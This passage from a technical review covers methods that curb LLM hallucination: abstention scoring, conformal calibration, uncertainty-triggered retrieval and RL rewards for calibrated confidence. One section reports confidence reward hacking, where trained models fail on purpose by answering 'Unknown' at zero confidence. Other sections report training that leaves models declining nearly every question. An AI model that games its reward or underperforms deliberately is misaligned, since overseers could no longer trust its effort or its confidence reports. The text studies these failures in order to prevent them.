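Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how different scoring rules affect the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. They ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Their published scores imply the following shares, with the safeguard's results after each arrow.

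| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard removed some right answers from every model, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. But with Gemini 3 Pro it removed 19 wrong answers for every 10 right ones, and the ratio was better for the other three models. If a right answer earns one point, the safeguard is therefore worth using with all four models when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

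The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, and the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the researchers told the models never to abstain, so the safeguard chose the better of two answers instead. The accuracy gains of one or two points there came from that choice, so they don't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

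Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for mistakes therefore makes it more cautious, but it is still too willing to answer.

### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better grading cannot solve the problem because a language model has no access to the truth. On this view, the model learns to produce "I don't know" in certain contexts, like any other phrase, and cannot tell when abstaining is appropriate. This objection is too strong as a general claim. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy detected wrong answers much better than chance, so models' outputs do contain information about which answers are likely to be wrong. The objection is much stronger for confident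 hallucinations, where that information is missing.

Kalai and colleagues respond to a similar claim by pointing out that a model can detect that it lacks an answer without having the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises another objection, that confidence thresholds would harm the user experience. On SimpleQA, the more cautious OpenAI model left about half the questions unanswered, which many users would find frustrating. But the right threshold depends on the task. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with inventing a capacity limit for a lift, where a mistake could be dangerous. They concede that users rarely state a threshold,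 so a model that does well when told the scoring rule may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary conversation. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstained also do not cover hedged answers such as "probably in autumn".

The arithmetic proves that scoring models on accuracy rewards guessing, but it is harder to test how much of today's hallucination results from that reward. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below o4-mini on accuracy, so developers do not always follow the incentive.

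### Putting the payoffs in the prompt

A developer can state a scoring rule in an ordinary prompt as well as in a test. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to state its confidence, lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and abstaining, and gives five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The main version gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. At confidence $c$, the expected score for answering is $c - (1-c)$, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only when $c$ is above 0.7.

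They asked the model for its best guess after every abstention to find out what it was withholding. This let them calculate the share of wrong answers withheld and the share of right answers kept. The sum of the two shares minus 1 measures how well the model chooses which answers to withhold. A model that withheld 40% of its answers at random would withhold 40% of the wrong ones and keep 60% of the right ones, scoring 0. A model that withheld every wrong answer and kept every right one would score 1.

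The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. One comparison method sorted the answers by stated confidence and kept as many as I-CALM did.

| Model | Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" prompt | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
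| GPT-5 mini | Confidence threshold | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" prompt | 70% | 33% | 47% | 84% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Confidence threshold | 71% | 33% | 48% | 85% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 50% | 88% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" prompt | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 1% | 0.01 |
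| Llama 3 8B | Confidence threshold | 45% | 57% | 64% | 64% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 69% | 81% | 0.49 |

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the choice score by an average of 28.7% over asking the model for a confidence and applying a threshold in software. The score rose by 78% on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and by 16% on Gemini, but fell by 8% on GPT-5 mini, the newest GPT model in the comparison. In a wider set of tests, the full prompt led to better choices than versions without the principles or the abstention reward in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

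With the payoffs removed from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Without the request to state its confidence, it answered only 25%, and its choice score fell to 0.30. Having to state a confidence seems to keep the model from refusing indiscriminately.

However, the model did not calculate expected scores. When the stated penalty rose from 1 to 100 points, the break-even confidence rose from 70% to over 99%, but the share of wrong answers withheld barely changed, from 48.1% to 47.4%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points increased that share to 77.6%. With that reward, the model should always have abstained, because a right answer earned only 1 point, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. Developers can therefore use payoffs to make a model more or less cautious, but they should measure the result because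 the payoffs do not set an exact threshold.

### The cost of abstaining too often

The plain "I don't know" prompt, which was only an instruction to admit uncertainty, can make models too cautious. With it, Llama 3 8B answered two questions in a thousand, and GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

Whether that is too much depends on the stakes. The next table shows GPT-5 mini's results as answers per 1,000 questions, scored first with I-CALM's own payoffs and then with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and no points for abstaining.

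| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score with I-CALM's payoffs | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 453 | 517 | 30 | −52 | −1,098 |
| "I don't know" prompt | 226 | 64 | 710 | 446 | 35 |
| Confidence threshold | 382 | 182 | 436 | 374 | −165 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 338 | −237 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |

Zong and colleagues describe the plain prompt as abstaining too much, but under either scoring rule it is the only method here that scores higher than never answering. I-CALM scores lower than never answering, even with the payoffs it states to the model. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the ranking changes completely and the model should answer every question. The same model could reasonably abstain often in a medical reference tool and answer everything in a pub quiz.

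Developers can also train a model with rewards for abstaining, which changes the model itself.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Choosing a threshold by trial and error gives no assurance about future questions. Conformal calibration, a statistical method that works with any confidence score, provides a limited one. It requires a set of questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions the system will face. With 99 such questions and a target of at most 10% wrong answers, the procedure is:

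1. The model answers all 99 questions, and the software records a confidence for each answer.
2. Each question gets a score. This is the confidence if the answer was wrong, and zero if it was right. The score is the level the threshold must reach to stop a mistake on that question.
3. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the threshold.
4. The system answers a new question only if its confidence is above the threshold.

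The number 90 comes from a general formula. With $n$ calibration questions and an error target $\alpha$, the position is:

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

The method works because nothing distinguishes the new question from the other 99 in advance. If we could add its score to the list, the score would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The system gives a wrong answer only if that score is above the threshold, which puts it in one of the top ten places, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 10%.

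Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used an equivalent rule. They choose the lowest threshold $\lambda$ that satisfies:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $L_n(\lambda)$ is the share of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. With 99 questions, nine wrong answers give $(9+1)/100 = 0.10$, so the threshold must leave at most nine wrong answers to meet a 10% target. The extra 1 allows for the new question, and it also means that 99 examples can never support a target below 1%.

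Their confidence score comes from sampling several answers to the same question and counting, for each answer, how many of the others match it. If six of ten answers give 3 July as a birthday, each of the six has five matches. The system returns an answer with the most matches, or abstains if even that answer has too few. The model itself judges whether two answers match, using a prompt that includes the question. In principle, it can therefore count "London" and "Paris" as matching when the question asks for any European capital, which would avoid the false alarms that semantic entropy gives on open questions.

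Comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 judgements if each judgement covers both directions. Another method takes only ten, by asking the model once per answer how many of the others match it. It then averages the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This average gives a finer scale than whole numbers, but calculating it requires access to token probabilities.

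Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on short trivia questions and on Temporal Sequences, a set of timetable puzzles whose answers were often long. They report that the error rate stayed within the chosen limit. Their scores led to fewer abstentions than scores based on sequence probability on the long answers, and the two did about equally well on trivia.

### What the guarantee leaves out

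The 10% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system receives 1,000 questions and answers 200, it could get 100 of those wrong and still meet the target, although half of the answers users see would be false. A developer who cares about the answers users see needs a limit on the share of those answers that are wrong, and Zong and colleagues derive a rule that provides one.

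The guarantee is also an average over questions. If 900 of the 1,000 questions are easy and the system answers 2% of them wrongly, it makes 18 mistakes. It can then answer 80 of the 100 hard ones wrongly and stay under the limit, with 98 mistakes in total. The guarantee is therefore not useful to someone who asks only about obscure people, and it doesn't mean that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being right.

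In addition, the average covers the choice of calibration questions. An unlucky set of 99 can produce a threshold that is too low, and every later user would be affected by it. Developers can ask for a threshold that works with 95% probability over the choice of calibration set, but this takes more data. A standard way to get that assurance adds a safety margin of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

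The margin is 12 percentage points for 99 questions, which is more than the 10% budget. For 1,000 questions it is about 4 points.

Finally, the new questions have to resemble the calibration questions. Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds on mathematics problems and found that they performed differently on trivia. A conformal threshold is not protected against this change either.

The guarantee still holds when the confidence score is poor, but the system becomes less useful. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to the truth. To keep wrong answers to 10% of all questions, the system has to withhold 75% of its answers, and 40% of the answers it does give will still be wrong. The share of answers withheld is therefore a better measure of a detector's quality than the guarantee is.

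### Deleting doubtful claims

Withholding a biography because of one doubtful date discards the rest of it too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the same calibration to individual claims. Their method splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score at or below a threshold.

Each calibration answer's score is the confidence of its most confident false claim. Suppose an answer has five claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the claims at 0.5 and 0.3 are false. The answer's score is 0.5, because deleting every claim at or below that confidence leaves only true claims. An answer with no false claims scores zero. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

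If that threshold is 0.8 and a new answer has claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.6, the software keeps the first two and deletes the others. The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the shortened answers will contain no false claim. An empty answer counts as a success. The guarantee is again an average over answers, so it does not mean that each remaining claim has a 90% chance of being true.

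The amount of text lost depends on the most confident mistakes. In the first example, raising the confidence of one false claim from 0.5 to 0.92 would raise the answer's score to 0.92, and blocking that claim would also remove two true ones. Long answers make this worse, because each extra claim is another chance for a confident mistake. Mohri and Hashimoto still report keeping most of the original text with guarantees of 80% to 90%. Stricter targets require more deletion, which can also make the remaining text unclear. If the software removes the sentence that introduces a person's employer, a later sentence about "the company" may no longer make sense.

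### Searching when the model is unsure

Abstaining and deleting only remove information. A system connected to a search engine can instead try to find the missing information. Searching before every answer takes time and fills the prompt with documents that may be unnecessary, so several methods search only when the model seems uncertain.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called FLARE. The model drafts its next sentence, and the software checks the probability of every token. If all the probabilities are above a threshold, the sentence stays. Otherwise, the software searches for relevant documents and the model rewrites the sentence with those documents in the prompt. The search query can be the draft without its unlikely words, so that a wrong guess doesn't skew the search results.

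In the earlier sentence "The magazine launched in 1962", "launched" had a probability of 0.6 and "1962" had 0.5. With a threshold of 0.55, the year triggers a search for "The magazine launched in". With a threshold of 0.65, "launched" would trigger a search even if the model were certain of the year, because FLARE, like sequence probability, is also affected by uncertainty about wording.

DRAGIN, by Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), tries to search only for words that matter to the rest of the text. It gives each token $i$ a score:

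$$S_i = H_i \times a_i \times s_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the token's entropy and $a_i$ is the largest attention weight it receives from any later token. The last factor, $s_i$, is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. In the magazine example, the entropy is 0.95 nats at "launched" and 1.03 at "1962", so entropy alone barely separates them. If the largest attention weight from later words is 0.1 for "launched" and 0.4 for "1962", their scores are 0.10 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.3, only the year triggers a search. DRAGIN builds the query from the words the model attends to most at that point, which can come from anywhere in the text. Like uncertainty heads, it works only with open models.

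Simpler scores may work as well as these pipelines for deciding when to search. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight recent retrieval methods with 27 general uncertainty scores on six question sets. The scores often needed less computation and were better at detecting when the model lacked the answer, while the final answers were about as accurate. A developer has good reason to start with a basic uncertainty score and add a more elaborate method only if it improves results on the questions the system is meant to answer.

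As Kalai and colleagues point out, a search may return nothing useful, and a model that has learned to guess will then guess anyway. Search also does little for mistakes that don't come from missing facts. For example, when asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the word contains only one D. The model needed to spell out the word, and a reasoning model that did so got it right.

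After a successful search, the errors to look for are intrinsic hallucinations rather than extrinsic ones. Semantic entropy detected intrinsic hallucinations worse than chance on RAGTruth, so a score that works well for deciding when to search may be a poor check on the resulting answer.

### Why confident errors get through

Suppose a model has learned a wrong birthday, gives 3 July in all ten samples, and assigns it a probability of 0.99. Under the payoff rule, the model should answer, because 0.99 is above both 0.75 and 0.9. Claim removal also keeps the date unless the threshold is extremely high. FLARE detects no unlikely token and DRAGIN detects almost no entropy, so neither starts a search. Passing uncertain questions to a larger model would not help either, because this answer does not look uncertain.

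The conformal guarantee still holds in such cases, but sometimes only because the system stops answering altogether. Suppose the model is unanimous and wrong on 12 of the 99 calibration questions. The target allows only nine wrong answers, and no threshold can separate these 12 from the right answers that are equally unanimous. The system can then meet the target only by setting the threshold above the highest possible score, which no answer can reach. If the model is unanimous and wrong on only five, the system can meet the target and keep answering, but errors of this kind will reach users.

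To catch errors the model makes confidently, a system needs a check that runs even when the model isn't unsure. It can search for evidence on every question of a certain kind, such as dates or drug doses, and compare the answer with what it finds. This takes more searches than looking up only uncertain answers, so it makes most sense where a mistake would have serious consequences.

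## Training models to act on their own uncertainty

Software that reacts only to a model's uncertainty misses the errors the model makes confidently. Training can change the model so that it declines more of the questions it would get wrong, or states a confidence closer to its real chance of being right. Most of these training methods use reinforcement learning, and they differ mainly in what they reward.

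### Teaching refusals by example

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) observed that ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to answer whether or not it knows the fact. Their method first finds the training questions that the model cannot answer, then fine-tunes the model to refuse them. In the common version, described in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the target answer for those questions becomes "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues report that the model's tendency to refuse carried over to tasks outside the training data.

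Models trained to decline questions they can't answer may also decline ones they can, even on subjects outside the training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning as a baseline for their own method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right. When Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory, this cut its wrong answers from 61% to 11% of questions, averaged over four question sets, but its right answers also fell from 23% to 10%. On school mathematics, which the training didn't cover, a model that had solved 83% of the problems declined 91% of them after R-Tuning. Researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so these figures could understate what R-Tuning can do. But the method has a built-in weakness, because its labels record what the model knew before training and stay fixed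 while the model changes.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning needs no such labels. The model writes several answers to each training question, the software gives each one a reward $r_i$, and training makes the better answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

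Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers.

| Answer | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 1.73 | +1 | 1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong (each) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

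With the two-valued reward, training discourages abstaining as much as it discourages a wrong answer. TruthRL's three-valued reward encourages abstaining here, because the model gets this question wrong more often than right. If the group had three right answers and one "I don't know", abstaining would have an advantage of −1.73, so training would discourage it. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the model has a 50% chance of being right, since a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains.

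Wei and colleagues trained on one question set, CRAG, and tested on it and three others. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Right, from memory | Wrong | Declined | Right, with documents | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | 15% | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Two-valued reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% |
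| Three-valued reward | 31% | 21% | 49% | 44% | 19% | 37% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and eliminated abstention. When the model had documents, the three-valued reward produced 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the two-valued reward, but also 8 fewer right ones.

The model also abstained selectively. On CRAG with documents, it declined 24% of all questions but 84.5% of a hard subset that almost no method could answer. On school mathematics, it declined only 2.7% of problems and still solved 85%. Some of the benefit came from better answers instead of more refusals. On questions comparing two things, wrong answers fell from 40% to 17% while abstentions rose only from 11% to 15%.

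Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining and concluded that zero works best. That conclusion depends on their measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also scores abstentions as zero. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with the +0.5 reward would score 51.6 on CRAG, and the model trained with a reward of zero would score 49.2. Developers should therefore choose training rewards that match the value of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions where the model will be used.

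### When training removes too many answers

Small changes in the reward can have large effects. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1. At confidence $c$, answering therefore has an expected score of $2c - 1$, which exceeds the reward $r$ for abstaining when $c > (1+r)/2$.

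| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45 / 49 / 7% | 65 / 27 / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, even a blind guess among four options does as well on average as abstaining, and both models stopped abstaining. With a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these shifts are far larger.

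Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the results for Qwen are less encouraging. With a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than before training, but also 17 fewer right ones. With a reward of zero, it gave about 10 fewer right answers and no fewer wrong ones. On open-ended mathematics, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems before training, so there was almost never an abstention for reinforcement learning to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Fine-tuning it first on examples with randomly chosen "I don't know" labels got it to abstain, but its right answers fell from 46% to 35%.

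Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why training can lead a model to decline everything. They give a success 1 point, a fallback such as abstaining $c$ points and an error none. If the model succeeds less often than $c$ early in training, abstaining earns more on average, so training makes it abstain more. Once the model almost always abstains, it produces almost no attempts to learn from, and the updates shrink towards zero. In a maze task with an easy "safe" square, ordinary training led the model to always take the safe option at every fallback reward they tested from 0.3 upwards.

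Their alternative maximises logarithms of probabilities instead of the average reward:

$$J = (1-c)\log p_{\text{success}} + c\,\log(1 - p_{\text{error}})$$

Raising the success rate by one percentage point adds the same amount to an average reward whatever the starting rate. It raises the logarithm of the success rate by 0.10 when the rate goes from 10% to 11%, but by 0.69 when it goes from 1% to 2%. Training on the logarithm therefore gives the model a stronger incentive to improve when its success rate is low, which keeps it from giving up altogether.

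On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious version of this training produced errors on 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% when training rewarded only success. The success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. These figures imply that the model declined to answer at least 73% of the problems. It would otherwise have gotten nearly all of those wrong, so declining lost few correct answers, but a user would still have received few solutions.

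### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstaining reduces the model's uncertainty to a yes-or-no decision. A stated confidence gives the user more information, provided it is honest. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome from the reward for a right answer:

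$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the model earns the most by stating that chance. With $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 1.0 earns $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.20$, and stating 0.3 earns 0.27. The first term, $p^2$, is the most an answer can earn on average, and it grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

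Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence needed to answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
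|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's confidence nearly calibrated on HotpotQA and lost less than a point of accuracy. On the other datasets, it roughly halved the model's original calibration error, while rewarding only correct answers increased it. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining expected calibration error of 0.21 is still large. On these datasets, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

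The advantage over a second model was smaller in mathematics. After training on mathematics problems, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, but the second model ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. However, using a second model requires running two models.

RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, so another test separated their effects. When the model trained only for right answers was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its output from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

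### Rewards that a model can game

The reward for a right answer is essential because without it, a model that honestly reported a confidence of 0.6 would receive −0.24 on average, while one that deliberately answered wrong and reported a confidence of 0 would receive 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this strategy confidence reward hacking and test which rewards allow it.

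Doubling the squared penalty in RLCR is enough to make the model gain by failing on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its highest expected reward becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one raises this threshold to about 0.65. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training with each reward, on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed and on the easier problems of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

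| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Squared penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell proportionally more on harder HotpotQA questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the trained models gamed the reward by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But models do not always learn to do this. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the doubled penalty left accuracy almost unchanged.

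Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to abstention. Recall the rule in which a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so that answering pays only above a confidence of $t$. Stating a confidence $c$ is like agreeing to answer under every threshold below $c$ and to abstain under every threshold above it. Adding up the payoffs, with a weight $w(t)$ for each threshold, gives these rewards for right and wrong answers:

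$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

They prove that any positive, continuous weight with a finite total gives a reward that favours both honesty and effort. With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the integrals are $1-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$, which is the RLCR reward. Training a model to report its confidence honestly therefore also trains it to abstain correctly at every threshold. Other weights punish overconfidence more or less than underconfidence, and models trained with them mostly leaned in the expected direction. A developer of a medical tool might choose a weight that pushes the model towards underconfidence.

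### Using sampled entropy as the target

RLCR learns from one right-or-wrong outcome per answer. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use the disagreement among sampled answers as a finer signal. They sample several answers to each training question, turn them into numerical representations of their meaning and compute an entropy from the similarities. A curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong converts this entropy into a probability of error, $u_{\text{cal}}$. The model then learns to state that probability, $u$, for an answer it has already written:

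$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u - u_{\text{cal}}|)$$

After training, the model outputs its uncertainty without repeated sampling. Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions and compared this reward with the squared penalty. Gaming was not a risk with either, because the answers were fixed before the model output its uncertainty.

| Method | Factual questions: ECE | AUROC | School mathematics: ECE | AUROC |
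|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Squared penalty | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy target | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The two rewards ranked answers about equally well, but the entropy target gave much better calibration. The squared penalty left the model worse calibrated on mathematics than it was without training, whereas Damani and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration on new tasks. It is unclear how general either result is, because the two experiments differ in their training data and in whether the answers change during training, and Jenane and colleagues tested one model on one new task.

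The entropy target also shares semantic entropy's weakness with errors that every sample repeats. Training rewards the model for stating low uncertainty about them.

### Putting the required confidence in the prompt

TruthRL trains a model to have one fixed level of caution. A more flexible model would answer or abstain depending on the required accuracy $p$ stated in the prompt. The natural reward for training such a model is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-p/(1-p)$ for a wrong answer, but in an earlier attempt the trained model behaved the same whatever the value of $p$.

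*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With $p = 0.5$, the rewards are 1 and −1, and so are the advantages. With $p = 0.9$, the rewards are 1 and −9, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the advantages are again 1 and −1 and the harsher penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, and few groups in the paper's training runs had three.

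They therefore subtract the mean without dividing, which gives advantages of ±1 and ±5. High targets would then dominate training, so they also multiply all rewards by $(1-p)^b$ and raise $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. This changes the size of the rewards but not the break-even point.

On eight sets of questions, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 made Qwen3 4B decline about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. Even so, the model responded more clearly to the target than GPT-5 mini did when only the penalty stated in its prompt changed. Arora and colleagues also trained a single model for several levels of caution, using instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses.

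### Answers from documents

When a model has documents to work from, a fixed reward for abstaining stays the same even if they make the question easy. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward to the question. It counts how many of the model's other attempts at the question were right and uses the count to estimate $h$, the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. Abstaining then earns $0.5(2h - 1)$. If one of six other attempts was right, $h$ is 0.94 and abstaining earns 0.44; if five were right, $h$ is 0.06 and abstaining loses 0.44.

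The method also penalizes wrong answers more when the model was confident. It measures confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, so the model does not have to state it. Every wrong answer loses 1 point plus half the squared confidence, or 1.41 points at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.05 at 0.3.

This lowered the average ECE by a relative 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. Average token probability also reflects uncertainty about wording, so it is a rough measure of confidence in the facts. The reward depends on whether an answer matches the reference, not on whether the documents support it, so a model could earn the full reward for a correct fact it recalled from training, even if that fact appears nowhere in the documents.

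### What the model learns

When a model's confidence scores improve, it may have learned to recognise its errors, or only to report how consistently it would answer. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested these two explanations on ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model, together with a probe on its internal states, to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Training and test questions came from different topics.

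Multiple-choice questions make it possible to measure both quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency is 1 minus the entropy over the $M$ options, divided by its maximum:

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88, so a confidence score that tracks accuracy would be near zero, while one that tracks consistency would be high.

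Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's correlation with accuracy was 0.73. Part of that rise may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence, rather than from the training.

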